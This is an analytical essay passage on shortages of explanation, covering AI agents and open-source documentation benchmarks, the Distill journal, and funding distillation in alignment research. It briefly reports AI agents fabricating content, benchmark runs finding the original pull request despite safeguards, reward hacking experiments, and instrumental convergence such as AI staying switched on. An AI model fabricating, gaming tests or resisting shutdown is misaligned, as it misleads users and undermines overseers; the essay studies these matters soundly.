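| Change compared with a world without AI agents | Users and developers both rely on AI for 70% of use | Only developers do |
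|---|---|---|
| Projects that developers start | −74% | +16% |
| Packages that they share | −70% | No change |
| Average quality of shared packages | −5% | +5% |
| Benefit to users | −36% | +5% |

The result depends on the assumption that rewards come only from direct users. Koren and colleagues calculate that at 70% agent use, the average reward per user could fall by only about 11% before developers started fewer projects than they do now. To prevent that, users of agents would have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users, or at least 84% of developers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share their subscription revenue with the packages their agents use, the way Spotify pays musicians.

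A lot of open-source software doesn't fit this assumption. Intel benefits from its work on Linux whether or not anyone reads the documentation. A programmer who writes a package for personal use and then uploads it doesn't depend on visitors either. The model fits best where people share software to be noticed or to win customers, as Tailwind Labs and many other small companies have done.

The size of the fall depends on how much work AI saves. In the paper's example, AI cuts the cost of developing a package by only about 12%, an estimate that draws on early field experiments with coding assistants. Agents have become much more capable since. By the same formulas, if AI cut the labour cost of a project by about five-sixths, developers would start as many projects as before. They would still share 70% fewer, because sharing would cost the same and earn less.

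The harm to users also depends on a less prominent assumption, that using a package directly and using it through an agent are closer substitutes than two different packages are. If this were false, users would be better off despite the missing packages. The assumption seems reasonable, since both ways of using a package do the same job, but the paper takes its estimate of how easily users switch between packages from a study of video games.

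### What fewer public questions mean

The paper bases its claim that AI replaces direct contact partly on a 2024 study of Stack Overflow by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that access to ChatGPT reduced activity on the site by about 25% within six months. They compared Stack Overflow with platforms whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, which makes other causes of the decline less likely. Traffic has continued to fall sharply since. Tailwind shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with downloads rising while Stack Overflow questions about it become rarer.

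A falling number of questions may just mean that people get help faster. But an answer on Stack Overflow stays there for the next person with the same problem, whereas an answer from an AI tool usually stays in one person's chat history. Some maintainers write a documentation page only after answering the same question many times. If users ask AI instead, the maintainer saves time but loses the reason to write the page and the evidence that somebody needed it.

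### AI as a writer of documentation

In the model, the cost of sharing a package stays the same, but that cost includes writing documentation, which AI can now do. The number of shared packages is proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of sharing. If AI cut that cost by 70%, developers would share as many packages as before even after losing 70% of their reward per user. The packages would be worse on average, though, because developers would have fewer projects to choose from. How much AI saves depends partly on how much of its writing someone has to correct.

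Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DoGBench*, tested whether AI agents can write documentation that an experienced technical writer would accept. They built 292 tasks from the histories of open-source projects such as Helm, PostHog and Mautic:

1. Find a past change to the code, or a user's report that something was missing from the documentation, and restore the project to its state just before anyone dealt with it.
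2. Hide the project's identity and cut the agent off from the internet, so that it can't look up what people actually wrote. In an earlier version of the test, 31% of runs had found the original pull request.
3. Give the agent one attempt either to update the documentation or to leave it alone. In 87 of the tasks, leaving it alone was correct.
4. Grade the result against a checklist for that task, with 16 items on average. A page with a critical fault, such as an invented command, can score at most 60 out of 100.

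The overall score combines the quality of the updates with the share of unnecessary updates that the agent avoided. These are the results for four of the seven agents, on 117 tasks whose checklists Liu and colleagues keep private:

| Model | Overall score | Average quality of needed updates | Needed updates without a critical fault | Correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 47.3 | 34.1 | 26.8% | 77.1% |
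| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 44.1 | 39.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.2 | 27.1 | 24.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.0 | 42.0 | 36.6% | 28.6% |

Only 6.1% of the updates contained fabricated content. More often, a plausible update left the reader unable to finish the task (45.5%) or contained a technical mistake (36.6%). In 30.1% of cases, the agent edited the first suitable page it found and left other affected pages out of date. For example, if the default separator in `load_table` changed from a comma to a semicolon, the agent might correct the reference page but not the tutorial.

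Liu and colleagues warn against reading these scores as a percentage of what an expert could do. The agents got one attempt and no comments, whereas a maintainer would normally ask for corrections. An AI model did the grading, though it agreed with people on 94% of a sample of checklist items. Liu works for Promptless, which makes an AI documentation tool and could benefit from low scores for general-purpose agents. Newer models will probably do better.

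Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol produced an update without a critical fault about two times in five, which could help a project that has nobody to write documentation. Someone still has to identify those updates and correct their lesser faults. Unnecessary edits add to this reviewing work, and GPT-5.5 made them in 25 of the 35 tasks where it should have changed nothing. The test also leaves out writing documentation from scratch, so it doesn't show whether AI could produce the 200-page introduction that Matplotlib's lead developer wanted.

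### Documentation for AI readers

AI agents also read documentation, and it is easier to measure whether it helps them than whether it helps people. In *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI write documentation for 12 Python projects. They then asked a model to use it to work out whether the project had a particular function, which files contained it and how it worked. All the methods of generating documentation had clear weaknesses, but the best one raised the agent SWE-Agent's success rate at fixing reported problems by 20%.

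Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, got a less encouraging result. They developed a way of describing code so completely that an AI model could rewrite the code from the description and pass the original tests. They then gave such descriptions to agents working on real problems in ten projects, but the descriptions didn't help when the agents could also read the source code. The two experiments don't strictly conflict, because they used different agents and different documentation, but an agent that can read the code quickly probably has less use for a summary of it.

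Many projects now write a file specifically for agents, often called AGENTS.md, with advice on how the project is organised and how to test changes. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one. Studies in 2026 compared agents working with and without such a file:

| Study | Design | Effect on success | Effect on cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* | One agent, 124 small changes from 10 repositories | Not measured | Median time 29% lower |
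| Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* | Four agents, 438 tasks from 23 repositories | No clear change | Cost 20–23% higher with a file written by AI, up to 19% higher with one written by developers |
| Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* | Two agents, 17 tasks from 3 repositories, 288 runs | No clear change | Little change overall |

The two studies counted different things, which makes it less surprising that the first row shows a saving and the second shows higher costs. In Lulla and colleagues' experiment, agents wrote less text and finished sooner, but the median total amount of text they read and wrote hardly changed. Gloaguen and colleagues measured the full price of each run, and their agents read more files and ran more tests when they had instructions.

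Developer-written files did better than AI-written ones. Agents' success rate rose by 2.4 percentage points on average with a developer's file and fell by 2 points with an AI-written one on the same tasks. Neither change is distinguishable from chance, but the difference between the two kinds of file is probably real. The AI-written files mostly contained an overview of the project, which didn't help agents find the right files any sooner. Agents did follow specific instructions, such as using a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

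Khatri looked at near misses, where an agent's work failed only a few tests, and concluded that these agents lacked skill rather than information about the project. In one exception, a project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran all the tests an average of 2.4 times per attempt with the warning, compared with 3.7 without it, and finished sooner. This comes from a handful of tasks, so it could be chance, but it makes sense. The agent can work out how the code is organised by reading it, but without a warning it has to spend 20 minutes running the tests to learn that they are slow.

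*Reversa* (2026), a paper on documenting old software for AI agents, cites an experiment by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed AI models' understanding of code, while missing documentation didn't necessarily do so. For projects whose users rely on AI, outdated documentation could therefore be a bigger problem than missing documentation.

### Does explanation on demand remove the shortage?

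For many questions, it probably does, because it gets around the paradox of documentation. An AI tool that can read the library's code will tell a newcomer in a few seconds to set `separator=";"`, without an expert spending four hours on a guide. The newcomer also describes their own file and what went wrong, which avoids one of the main weaknesses in Liu and colleagues' test, where agents often described software without considering how readers would use it. AI may well be better at answering questions than at writing documentation pages, much as Stack Overflow's volunteers were.

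AI answers can be wrong. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of how well AI answers questions about code, models made something up in 58.3% of their answers on average. The models tested, such as OpenAI's o3, dated from 2025 or earlier, and current ones should be more reliable. Errors in AI answers are also harder to correct than errors on a page. If a published guide gives the wrong separator, the first few of its 500 readers may complain, and the maintainer can fix it for the rest. If an AI tool gives the wrong answer to 50 of the 500 users, each finds out alone, and nobody corrects it for the others.

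AI can't explain what nobody has recorded. The code for `load_table` shows that it reads the whole file into memory, but it may not show that the designers tried reading the file in pieces and abandoned that approach because it broke another feature. An AI tool will usually give a plausible reason for the design anyway, and a user who accepts it won't ask the maintainer. Before AI, an unanswered question on a public site at least showed that an explanation was missing.

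AI therefore seems to remove much of the shortage of instructions while hiding the shortage of reasons. Maintainers could also use AI to find what is missing, by asking it the questions that newcomers usually ask, checking the answers, and writing down only what it got wrong or had to guess. That would take much less time than writing complete documentation, and the few resulting pages would contain things that only the maintainer knows.

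## Distill and the shortage of explanation in research

Researchers, like maintainers, know a lot that they never write down for anyone else. Olah and Carter called the result "research debt" and tried to reduce it by launching the journal Distill, where a good explanation would count as a scientific publication. Its editors stopped publishing it after about five years, partly because they no longer believed that this kind of credit was what explainers lacked.

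### Why researchers explain too little

*Research Debt* compares learning a subject to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller by adding its results to the top. Olah and Carter think good tutorials, reviews and textbooks could remove much of the difficulty, which students tend to treat as a rite of passage. People don't see that this is possible because they are used to mediocre explanations and treat the rare excellent one as a miracle instead of a sign that the rest could be better.

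The essay also gives a formula for how explaining becomes more valuable as a field grows. In a group of N researchers who want to follow one another's work, each spends some time, a, explaining their own and some time, b, understanding each colleague's. The total per person is a + b(N − 1). Suppose that a quick write-up takes 40 hours and leaves each reader ten hours of work, while a careful one takes 80 hours and leaves each reader five:

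| Size of the group | Hours per person with quick write-ups | Hours per person with careful ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 100 |
| 9 | 120 | 120 |
| 50 | 530 | 325 |

In the group of 50, everyone gains if everyone writes carefully. But a researcher who does so alone spends 40 extra hours, saves colleagues 245 hours in total and gets none of that time back. This is a form of the free-rider problem. If each person can spare 300 hours, careful writers can keep up with one another in a group of up to 45, and quick writers in a group of up to 27. Beyond those sizes, Olah and Carter expect people to specialise and the field to fragment. Few researchers try to follow everybody, so the real savings are smaller than those in the table.

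Olah and Carter think so few researchers do this work because they can't spare time from producing results. People who would like to specialise in explaining have no career path and nowhere to learn, and their colleagues don't regard the work as a real research contribution. Some researchers want their results to look difficult, or want to hide that the results are dull or that nobody can reproduce them, but Olah and Carter don't think such motives matter much to good researchers. They don't think researchers dislike explaining either.

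By contrast, most of the Python contributors Geiger and colleagues interviewed enjoyed writing documentation less than writing code. Explaining research may be more fun than documenting software, since reworking an idea is closer to research than listing a function's inputs is. But Olah was already a very popular explainer by 2017, so he probably heard more often from people who love explaining than from people who avoid it.

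A single good textbook wouldn't eliminate the debt, according to the essay, because one author doesn't have the energy to rework every idea. Olah and Carter wanted to support many people who write explanations, and began with a journal, a prize and free tools for making interactive articles.

### How Distill worked

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal *Distill*, a collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and others, in a post on Google's research blog. *Distill* published new research as well as articles that only explained or reviewed existing work, which few journals in the field would have counted as a contribution. It asked reviewers to judge how well an article communicated, as well as whether it was sound and advanced the field's discussion. Many articles had diagrams that readers could manipulate. *Distill* warned authors that writing and illustrating an article often took more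 than 100 hours.

Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*, about a technique for training machine-learning models faster, is one of the best-known Distill articles. While turning his mental picture of the mathematics into an interactive diagram, Goh found places where that picture was incomplete. His experience supports Olah and Carter's claim that explaining an idea can improve it.

Distill had no trouble finding readers, unlike Stack Overflow's Documentation. Distill (2018) reported over a million readers in little more than a year, with only 12 papers. Those papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put Distill in the top 2% of academic journals, although the editors admitted that a high average is easier with so few papers.

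The editors were volunteers with research jobs. They knew that most researchers lacked the design skills for such articles, so they helped with diagrams and prose, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. They then had to decide whether to publish articles they had helped improve. By 2018 this double role had made some reviews slow and indecisive, and the editors dropped their policy of mentoring authors.

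The prize suffered from the same lack of time. Distill planned to give awards of $10,000 every year from a fund of $125,000, to which Olah, DeepMind and others contributed. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave $25,000, hoping to meet researchers who write clearly about machine learning and might also be willing to think and write about the risks of advanced AI (*Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*). The prize attracted 59 entries, including lecture series many hours long that the editors had no good way to judge. They had meant to choose the first winners by the end of February 2018, but were still deciding in August, and blamed their own perfectionism among other things. Distill's page about the prize names no winner.

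### Why Distill's editors stopped

In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that became indefinite. The editors had expected that a proper journal would let people earn academic credit for explanations, and that more people would then write them. After four years they doubted this, because they thought open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were not persuaded by the journal. They had also concluded that the main obstacles for authors were the effort involved and the need to be good at both science and design.

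Running a journal also got in the way of the work the editors cared about. They sometimes contributed enough to an article to deserve co-authorship, but a co-author can't also be an independent judge. Critics saw the editors' own articles as self-promotion, so the team held back several that it thought readers would value. Early on, editors often spent 50 hours or more improving a submission, about as much work as writing a short article. Several burned out. They also worried that running Distill half-heartedly would discourage someone else from starting a better journal.

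Distill was meant to support a new community of explainers, but after five years it still depended heavily on Olah and Carter, the editors who had announced it. Excluding its two editorials, Distill lists 30 pieces, some of them collections of several articles. Olah or Carter co-wrote 13 of the 30.

The editors had good reason to defend their original theory, so their abandoning it is fairly strong evidence against it. But Distill asked for much more than a clear explanation. Writing well and drawing ordinary figures takes less time and no training in web design, so academic credit might be enough to persuade people to do it. Distill's editors were also unpaid, so its experience doesn't show whether paying them would have changed the outcome. Google's grants for technical writers had a similar weakness, because the people who had to check the work got little or nothing for it.

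### Wentworth's call and the replies

John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers* recommends Olah and Carter's essay but asks for people to distill research rather than a new place to publish. Wentworth thought independent distillers would be limited by two scarce skills, inventing new examples and finding the intuitive core of a mathematical argument, while for those who work with a research team the hard part would be finding one. He thought both should do most of the work of communication, so that it takes little effort from the researcher or the reader.

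The post gives two examples of existing distillers, and neither quite fits the job it describes. Rob Miles makes YouTube videos about alignment for a wider audience than Wentworth had in mind. Mark Xu wrote up the ideas of the researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, but apparently as preparation for doing research. Wentworth expected this to be a common path. If so, the field would keep losing explainers just as they became good at explaining.

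Wentworth advised newcomers to write a few samples and apply for a grant, for example from the FTX Future Fund. The fund collapsed seven months later along with its funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

LessWrong lists about 40 later posts and comments that link to *Call For Distillers*. Judging by their titles, most are about careers, training or a student distillation contest, and only a few explain research. One of those few is an illustrated introduction to finite factored sets, a mathematical theory of cause and time. The list is only a rough guide, because distillers needn't link to the post that inspired them. But it fits the view of the reader who had begun to flinch at the word "distillation". That reader pointed out that Wentworth had asked for distillers, and that contests and exercises mostly produce distillations by people who are still learning.

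Learners have a good reason to write distillations. One alignment researcher wrote that most of the distillations on the forum, including several of the researcher's own, had been useful exercises for their writers but didn't help almost anyone else. This reverses the paradox of documentation, because the writers gained a lot but many couldn't yet write a page that helped others.

Another critic argued that almost nobody can reliably produce good explanations, so encouragement and money would bring in mostly mediocre ones. Students can take a course in writing mathematical proofs, but there is no equivalent for explaining, and the critic wanted people to study what makes explanations work. Wentworth agreed that the call had not addressed the main bottleneck, but thought money could still help if it went to the few people who were already good at explaining. Finding them should be easier than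 finding good researchers, because anyone can read their work. The main danger is that readers feel they have understood when they haven't, so a funder should check whether readers can use what they learned.

Some people who replied rejected the idea of a separate job for explaining research. A researcher who had spent months on explanatory writing suspected that nobody would learn as much from reading it as the researcher had from writing it, and encouraged active researchers to write explanations too, even if it slowed down their new results. A mathematician compared a field in which authors have to explain themselves thoroughly with one in which poor explanations are standard. The second sometimes moves faster, but gaps in its foundations cause trouble later, and its researchers miss important points hidden in details that nobody wrote out. If this is right, explaining is partly a way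 of checking results, and a field that leaves it to specialists may take longer to find its mistakes.

### Evidence of a shortage in alignment

All the evidence above about alignment is testimony, and most of it comes from one forum in 2022. There seems to be no survey of alignment researchers comparable to the one in 2017 in which GitHub at least asked thousands of people whether they had run into bad documentation. Nobody appears to have asked alignment researchers how often they fail to understand a colleague's result, or how long it takes them when they do understand one.

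The existing surveys ask about other things. *Expert Survey*, from 2025, asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical safety research by importance and tractability. It compares kinds of research, so a lack of explanation would hardly show up in it. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers doubted the field was on track to solve alignment, but were impressively accurate at predicting their colleagues' opinions of different research directions. That accuracy is only weak evidence against severe fragmentation, because people can know which approaches are popular without being able to follow the papers.

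Employers don't seem to be looking for people to explain research either. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025 for MATS Research, which trains new alignment researchers. Technical organisations mainly lacked senior people who could supervise juniors, and wanted recruits with good judgement about which research to pursue. Strong communication was very important for governance jobs, which consist largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts. Some organisations also wanted more people to coordinate research and translate it into action. The report lists no need for someone to explain technical results to other researchers.

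This doesn't show that such explanations are plentiful, because if explanation is a public good, we would expect few job advertisements for it even during a severe shortage. The interviews are better evidence about whether a would-be distiller could find a salaried job, and they suggest this would be difficult.

Funders have paid for some work of this kind. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded a map of technical AI safety research that Arb Research published in 2025. The map sorts papers and posts by research agenda, and its compilers call even this summary "still too long to read". A map helps people find research, but they still have to understand what they find.

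The most concrete recent step is the Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone that October. It will accept "insightful translational and synthesis work" that isn't strictly new, if the work is correct and would be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read. It rejects surveys without deep synthesis. Its founders are trying part of what Distill tried, but their main complaints in April 2026 were that alignment research was scattered across many venues and that forums lacked careful review, not that research was poorly explained.

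The Alignment Journal has apparently learned from the problems of unpaid editing. It plans to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 per paper, and to pay extra to one who writes a public "reviewer abstract", a short text on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and on who should read it. In a trial at a 2025 alignment conference, reviewers got $100 for each abstract. The organisers had expected arguments with authors but had very few. A reviewer abstract is much shorter than the explanations Wentworth wanted, but it is written by someone other than the author who has read the paper closely.

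### Introductory ideas and recent results

The complaint may also be too broad. Alignment has videos, courses and many essays on its basic arguments, probably more introductions than a newcomer can use. In one forum discussion, a participant said they would have expected physics to lack distillation more than alignment does, and asked what was missing. Someone replied by pointing to recent experiments on reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. There were plenty of old arguments that this would happen, but the person replying wanted an account of when it happens and in which kinds of model.

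If that exchange is typical, alignment has introductions but lacks explanations for people who already know the basics, whereas NumPy was short of tutorials. This makes sense, because an introduction has a large audience and a newcomer can learn the subject by writing one. An explanation of last month's experiment needs an expert to write it, may interest only a few dozen people, and may go out of date before many of them have read it.

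People may not read introductions to an idea even when there are many. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the oldest and most often explained ideas in alignment research. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The experts least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with such concepts, so the paper suggests starting by explaining the basics.

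Unconcerned people may have had less reason to read about the subject, and some of the other 79% may know instrumental convergence by another name. Also, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many had reached that view without knowing the term. The results show a gap in what AI experts have read, but another introduction to the concept might do little to close it. The survey provides almost no evidence about whether alignment researchers can understand one another's work.

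Counting the papers that lack an explanation would replace much of the guessing from forum comments. Someone could draw 100 papers at random from Arb Research's map and look for a public explanation of each by anyone other than its authors, much as Open Web Docs listed the browser features that had no page. They could then ask a few researchers from neighbouring areas to read the papers and see where they got stuck. The work would take a few weeks. Most of the forum comments also date from before ChatGPT. In one, a person replying to Wentworth suggested training GPT-3 to distil posts and expected the result to be mainly entertaining. Researchers can now ask a far better model to explain a paper, so even an accurate account of the shortage in 2022 might not hold today.

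## What the open-source remedies suggest for alignment research

The open-source remedies were designed for software with many users, who can test the instructions themselves. Alignment research has few readers, and they often disagree about what a result means. Some of the remedies could still work for alignment research, though probably in a different form.

### A few readers and a few funders

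Most users of a popular library gain too little from its documentation to pay for it. An alignment paper has far fewer readers, and philanthropies, governments and AI companies fund most of their work. Free riding among these readers matters less because the same few funders pay many of them.

In the earlier example of 50 researchers, a careful write-up took its author 40 extra hours and saved 49 colleagues five hours each. A funder who pays the salaries of the author and nine of those colleagues pays for 40 extra hours and saves 45, so the careful version is worth funding even if the funder doesn't care about the other 40 readers. This is another example of Olson's privileged group, with the funder as the member who pays.

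The price also looks modest next to the cost of the research. The Alignment Journal estimates that a typical research paper in the US costs $50,000 to $200,000, including salaries. An explanation at $10,200, the average request for a Google grant in 2021, would add about 5% to 20% to that cost. A funder who thinks the paper was worth its cost should pay for an explanation that makes it at least that much more useful.

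If funders aren't paying for explanations, they may have judged that another paper is worth more than an explanation of the last one, or they may not have noticed the problem. Software users make a shortage of documentation visible by asking questions and reporting bugs, but a reader who gives up on an alignment paper doesn't write to its funder. Stopping work finally brought in sponsors for the Linux manual pages, but it wouldn't help a distiller, because few people would notice that explanations had stopped appearing. When a handful of funders decide which ideas get explained, unfashionable ones may also wait a long time.

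### Explanations that nobody can run

Readers can settle most doubts about a how-to guide by running the software, but many arguments in alignment have nothing to run. A commenter on *An alignment journal coming soon* argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical and lack foundational concepts and data, and conceded that reviewers would find very speculative work especially hard to judge. In a post on its plans for using AI, the Alignment Journal notes that the field has few settled conventions about methods because it draws on machine learning, philosophy, decision theory and game theory, among others.

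Instrumental convergence, for example, is the claim that agents with different final goals tend to share sub-goals. A distiller has to present it either as a result about idealised agents or as a prediction about real systems. A researcher who favours the other reading will call the explanation wrong, and no test will settle the disagreement. The original author can confirm what they meant, but is not a neutral judge of whether the claim is right.

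The Alignment Journal's reviewer abstracts, which will appear beside the authors' own, offer one way to handle disputes over how to explain a paper. The authors don't have to endorse the reviewer's text. If they can't accept the wording, the editor tries to find a compromise, and they can withdraw the paper if that fails. Reviewers may sign their abstracts, so readers can see whose view they are getting. A signed abstract doesn't establish who is right, but it is more honest than an anonymous explanation that presents one side of a dispute as settled.

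Authors can also test whether readers understand an idea, even when nobody can test the idea itself. A few people could read the explanation and write down what the claim rules out and what evidence would count against it, and the author could mark their answers. If most of the answers are wrong, the explanation has failed, whether or not the claim is true.

### Learning the subject and keeping up with it

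Projects in Google's programme often underestimated how long a writer would need to learn the software, but a good writer can learn most libraries in weeks or months. Alignment theory may take much longer. *Call For Distillers* treats two skills as scarce, inventing examples and finding the core of an argument, and both come close to doing research. Wentworth had worked out the mathematics personally but still didn't have a post that explained well why the result was interesting. An outsider is unlikely to write such a post after a month of reading.

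The difficulty varies a lot within the field. A paper that trains a model in a few documented steps and measures what it does is much closer to software than a new theory of abstraction is. Remedies that bring in outside writers should therefore work better for experiments than for theory.

A distillation of a paper also needs less upkeep than a software tutorial. Each new release of a library can make its documentation wrong, but a published paper doesn't change, so an accurate explanation of it stays accurate. Later work may refute the paper or make it irrelevant, but the distillation perhaps needs only an occasional note about what later researchers found.

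But it may have less time to be useful. Suppose a paper on last month's experiment will have 40 serious readers, half of them in the first three months. If the funder has to hold an application round before the writer can finish, and the explanation arrives after nine months, it can help at most 20 people. Slow remedies suit ideas that people will still be using in several years.

### Short grants

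The nearest equivalent of Google Season of Docs would pay someone about $10,000 to explain one result or line of research over a few months. Going by the open-source record, it would attract plenty of applicants, and there is some evidence of this in AI safety too. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the Frame Fellowship, a residential programme for people who make videos, blogs and similar material, chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for its first round in early 2026. These people address the public, so the figure is weak evidence of how many could explain a proof to other researchers.

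Researchers' time would probably be the bottleneck, as maintainers' time was in open source. Suppose a researcher could write a good explanation in 160 hours. A distiller on a $10,200 grant works 320 hours, at about $32 an hour, and takes up 40 hours of the researcher's time with questions and corrections. If the researcher would otherwise have written the explanation, the grant frees 120 hours, and 30 such grants free 3,600, or about two years of one person's work. If the researcher would never have written it, 30 grants use up 1,200 hours of researchers' time and produce 30 explanations that would not otherwise exist. That may be worthwhile, but a grant that doesn't allow for the researcher's time risks ending like Catalyst's, with small corrections waiting for someone to read them. Paying researchers $100 an hour for their 40 hours would raise the cost of each grant by about 40%.

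A distiller who doesn't understand an argument can still shorten the sentences, define the terms and redraw a figure. The page will look better, but the reader will still get stuck at the step where the author did.

Funders could reduce this risk by choosing people who already understand the work, such as someone who has just repeated the experiment. They would still remember what was confusing, would need less of the author's time and could start at once.

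Grants might also fund parts of explanations that others can reuse. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) attributes Distill's difficulties partly to each article needing a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. It proposes interactive diagrams that any author could embed, so that a paper using a well-known method could borrow an existing explanation of it. Software projects already share documentation templates in a similar way. Authors who use a shared diagram have no more reason to pay for it than users of a free library do, so grants are well suited to funding the first set. AI can now write much of the code for such diagrams, which leaves the subject specialist as the scarcest of the three experts.

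### Permanent posts and what the money buys

An alignment funder could instead employ distillers permanently, either in a small independent team or inside a research group. Thirty grants at the 2021 average request come to about $306,000, which is a little under half of what Open Web Docs spent on its staff in 2025. The two sums bought different things:

| | Google's 2021 grants | Open Web Docs in 2025 |
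|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $306,000 | $664,000 |
| Who did the work | Writers hired by 30 organisations, each for one project | About three permanent staff |
| What it produced | 30 projects, half of which wrote tutorials or how-to guides | 316 changes to MDN, 14% of its reviews, and work on missing pages and browser data |
| What lasted | Four of the 24 organisations that answered were still paying their writers | Nearly the whole team stayed, with a funding gap forecast for 2026 |

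Dividing Open Web Docs' payroll by its changes gives about $2,100 per change, which overstates the cost of permanent staff relative to grants, because the payroll also covered checking volunteers' work and finding out which pages were missing. No grant paid for either. The grants also cost more than $306,000, because that figure leaves out Google's own staff and most of the hours that maintainers spent answering writers' questions.

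At what Open Web Docs spent per person in 2022, $306,000 would pay for a little under two full-time alignment distillers for a year. Two people might explain 12 results a year if each result took one person two months, as it did Wentworth. Thirty grants could produce more explanations, but by different authors, most of whom would be starting from scratch. Kerrisk's fellowship suggested that a salary mostly buys more hours from someone who is already good. If a field has only a few such people, it makes sense to pay them for longer before paying more people.

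Permanent distillers could also organise other people's work, as paid staff did for MDN. They could correct the best distillations that learners write, merge duplicates and keep a list of important papers that nobody has explained. That wouldn't help if correcting the mistakes in most learners' distillations took longer than writing new explanations.

Few such jobs seem to exist in 2026. In one advertisement, *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, OpenAI offers $220,000 to $245,000 a year plus equity for editing system cards, which are reports on how the company tested a model, and other explanations of its safety work for outsiders. It lists the job under marketing. A company has a commercial reason to explain its own safety measures, much as browser makers have a reason to fund MDN, but it has little reason to explain a rival's results or a critic's argument.

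A research group has a better reason to employ the adjunct distiller Wentworth describes in *Call For Distillers*, because the group keeps much of the benefit. Wentworth expects an adjunct to save researchers' time and speed up the research by supplying good examples. Explanations for outsiders would then be a by-product of work the group already wants. The position would be hard to keep filled, though, if many adjuncts move on to research, as Wentworth expects.

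### Explanation as a condition of publication

Journals, conferences or funders could adopt the equivalent of a software project's documentation rule by requiring every paper to include an explanation that a researcher from a neighbouring area can follow. Software documentation rules cover one change at a time, and scientific Python still has a shortage of tutorials despite them. A similar rule in alignment would produce explanations of single papers but not of how a dozen papers fit together.

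Authors will meet a journal's explanation requirement only if they think acceptance is worth the effort. If they find it too heavy, they can post the paper on a forum or a preprint server instead, and a new journal has little leverage over them. A funder can ask for more, because it pays for months of work and can make the last payment depend on the explanation.

AI has made such rules easier to satisfy and therefore less useful. An author can have a model write an accessible summary in a minute, but so can the reader. It would be better to require things that only the authors know, such as why they expected the result, what they tried that failed, and what would change their minds. A page of these notes might take half a day to write.

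The Alignment Journal pays a reviewer to do some of the explaining instead. The reviewer abstract should be one to three paragraphs long and tell potential readers about a paper's caveats, implications and relation to earlier work. One proposed pay scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review is early and $300 for writing the abstract. This largely escapes the paradox of documentation, because a reviewer who has spent days understanding someone else's paper has just done what later readers will have to do, and is paid to record it.

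The journal considers about $3,000 per paper a reasonable amount to spend on reviewers, so $306,000 would cover roughly 100 papers, each with a reviewer abstract. The abstracts would be far shorter than the explanations a grant could buy. They help people decide whether to read a paper but don't explain its proofs. The money would also pay for checking the papers, which no distillation grant does.

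Paying reviewers could cause problems too. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money, so the journal plans to let them donate it to charity, which is a weaker incentive. The journal also notes that Stack Overflow had to keep adjusting its points system to stop people gaming it, and says it may change or end the payments. In the trial, which cost about $850 a paper, the first reports came in on time but replies after the conference were slow. The organisers couldn't tell whether this was because the payments covered only the reports or because the deadline had passed.

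### Whether authors should explain their own work

Requiring authors to explain their own work has several advantages. They know why they made each choice, so they can't accidentally misrepresent their own intentions, and nobody will accuse them of plagiarism. Writing the explanation may also show them a gap in the argument while they can still fix it. If specialists write the explanations instead, authors may stop trying to be clear.

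Wentworth argues in reply for dividing the labour, because explaining takes even good explainers long enough to delay their next result. If a distiller can do most of the work of closing the gap between researcher and reader, both save time. Authors also struggle to see what a newcomer will find hard, as contributors to scientific Python libraries found.

The author doesn't have to write the explanation for it to serve as a check. Someone else who tries to explain a proof and can't get from one line to the next has found either a missing step or a mistake, and is less likely than the author to skip over it. But the open-source record suggests that this would take more of the researcher's time than Wentworth expects. Grant-funded writers needed a lot of help from maintainers even to write installation instructions. A workable arrangement would have authors record their reasons and answer questions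 while someone else finds the examples and the order in which to present them. This would probably take authors days instead of months.

### Credit

Prizes and public thanks take little money or effort, and alignment is a small enough field for a respected researcher's opinion to reach most of the people who matter. If 40 people a year published distillations and awards worked as well as they did on the German Wikipedia, giving each of them an award would keep about three more of them writing the following month. That would be worth sending 40 messages, but it wouldn't produce an explanation of any particular paper.

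Rewards that depend on readers' votes would do worse, because a distillation with 40 readers would probably attract even fewer votes than Stack Overflow's examples did. Allowing comments on a page doesn't bring in many contributions either. Oderinwale notes that most papers on alphaXiv, a site where readers can comment on preprints, have no comments, and suggests that researchers elsewhere may hold back for fear of offending colleagues. The alignment field is small enough for that fear to be reasonable.

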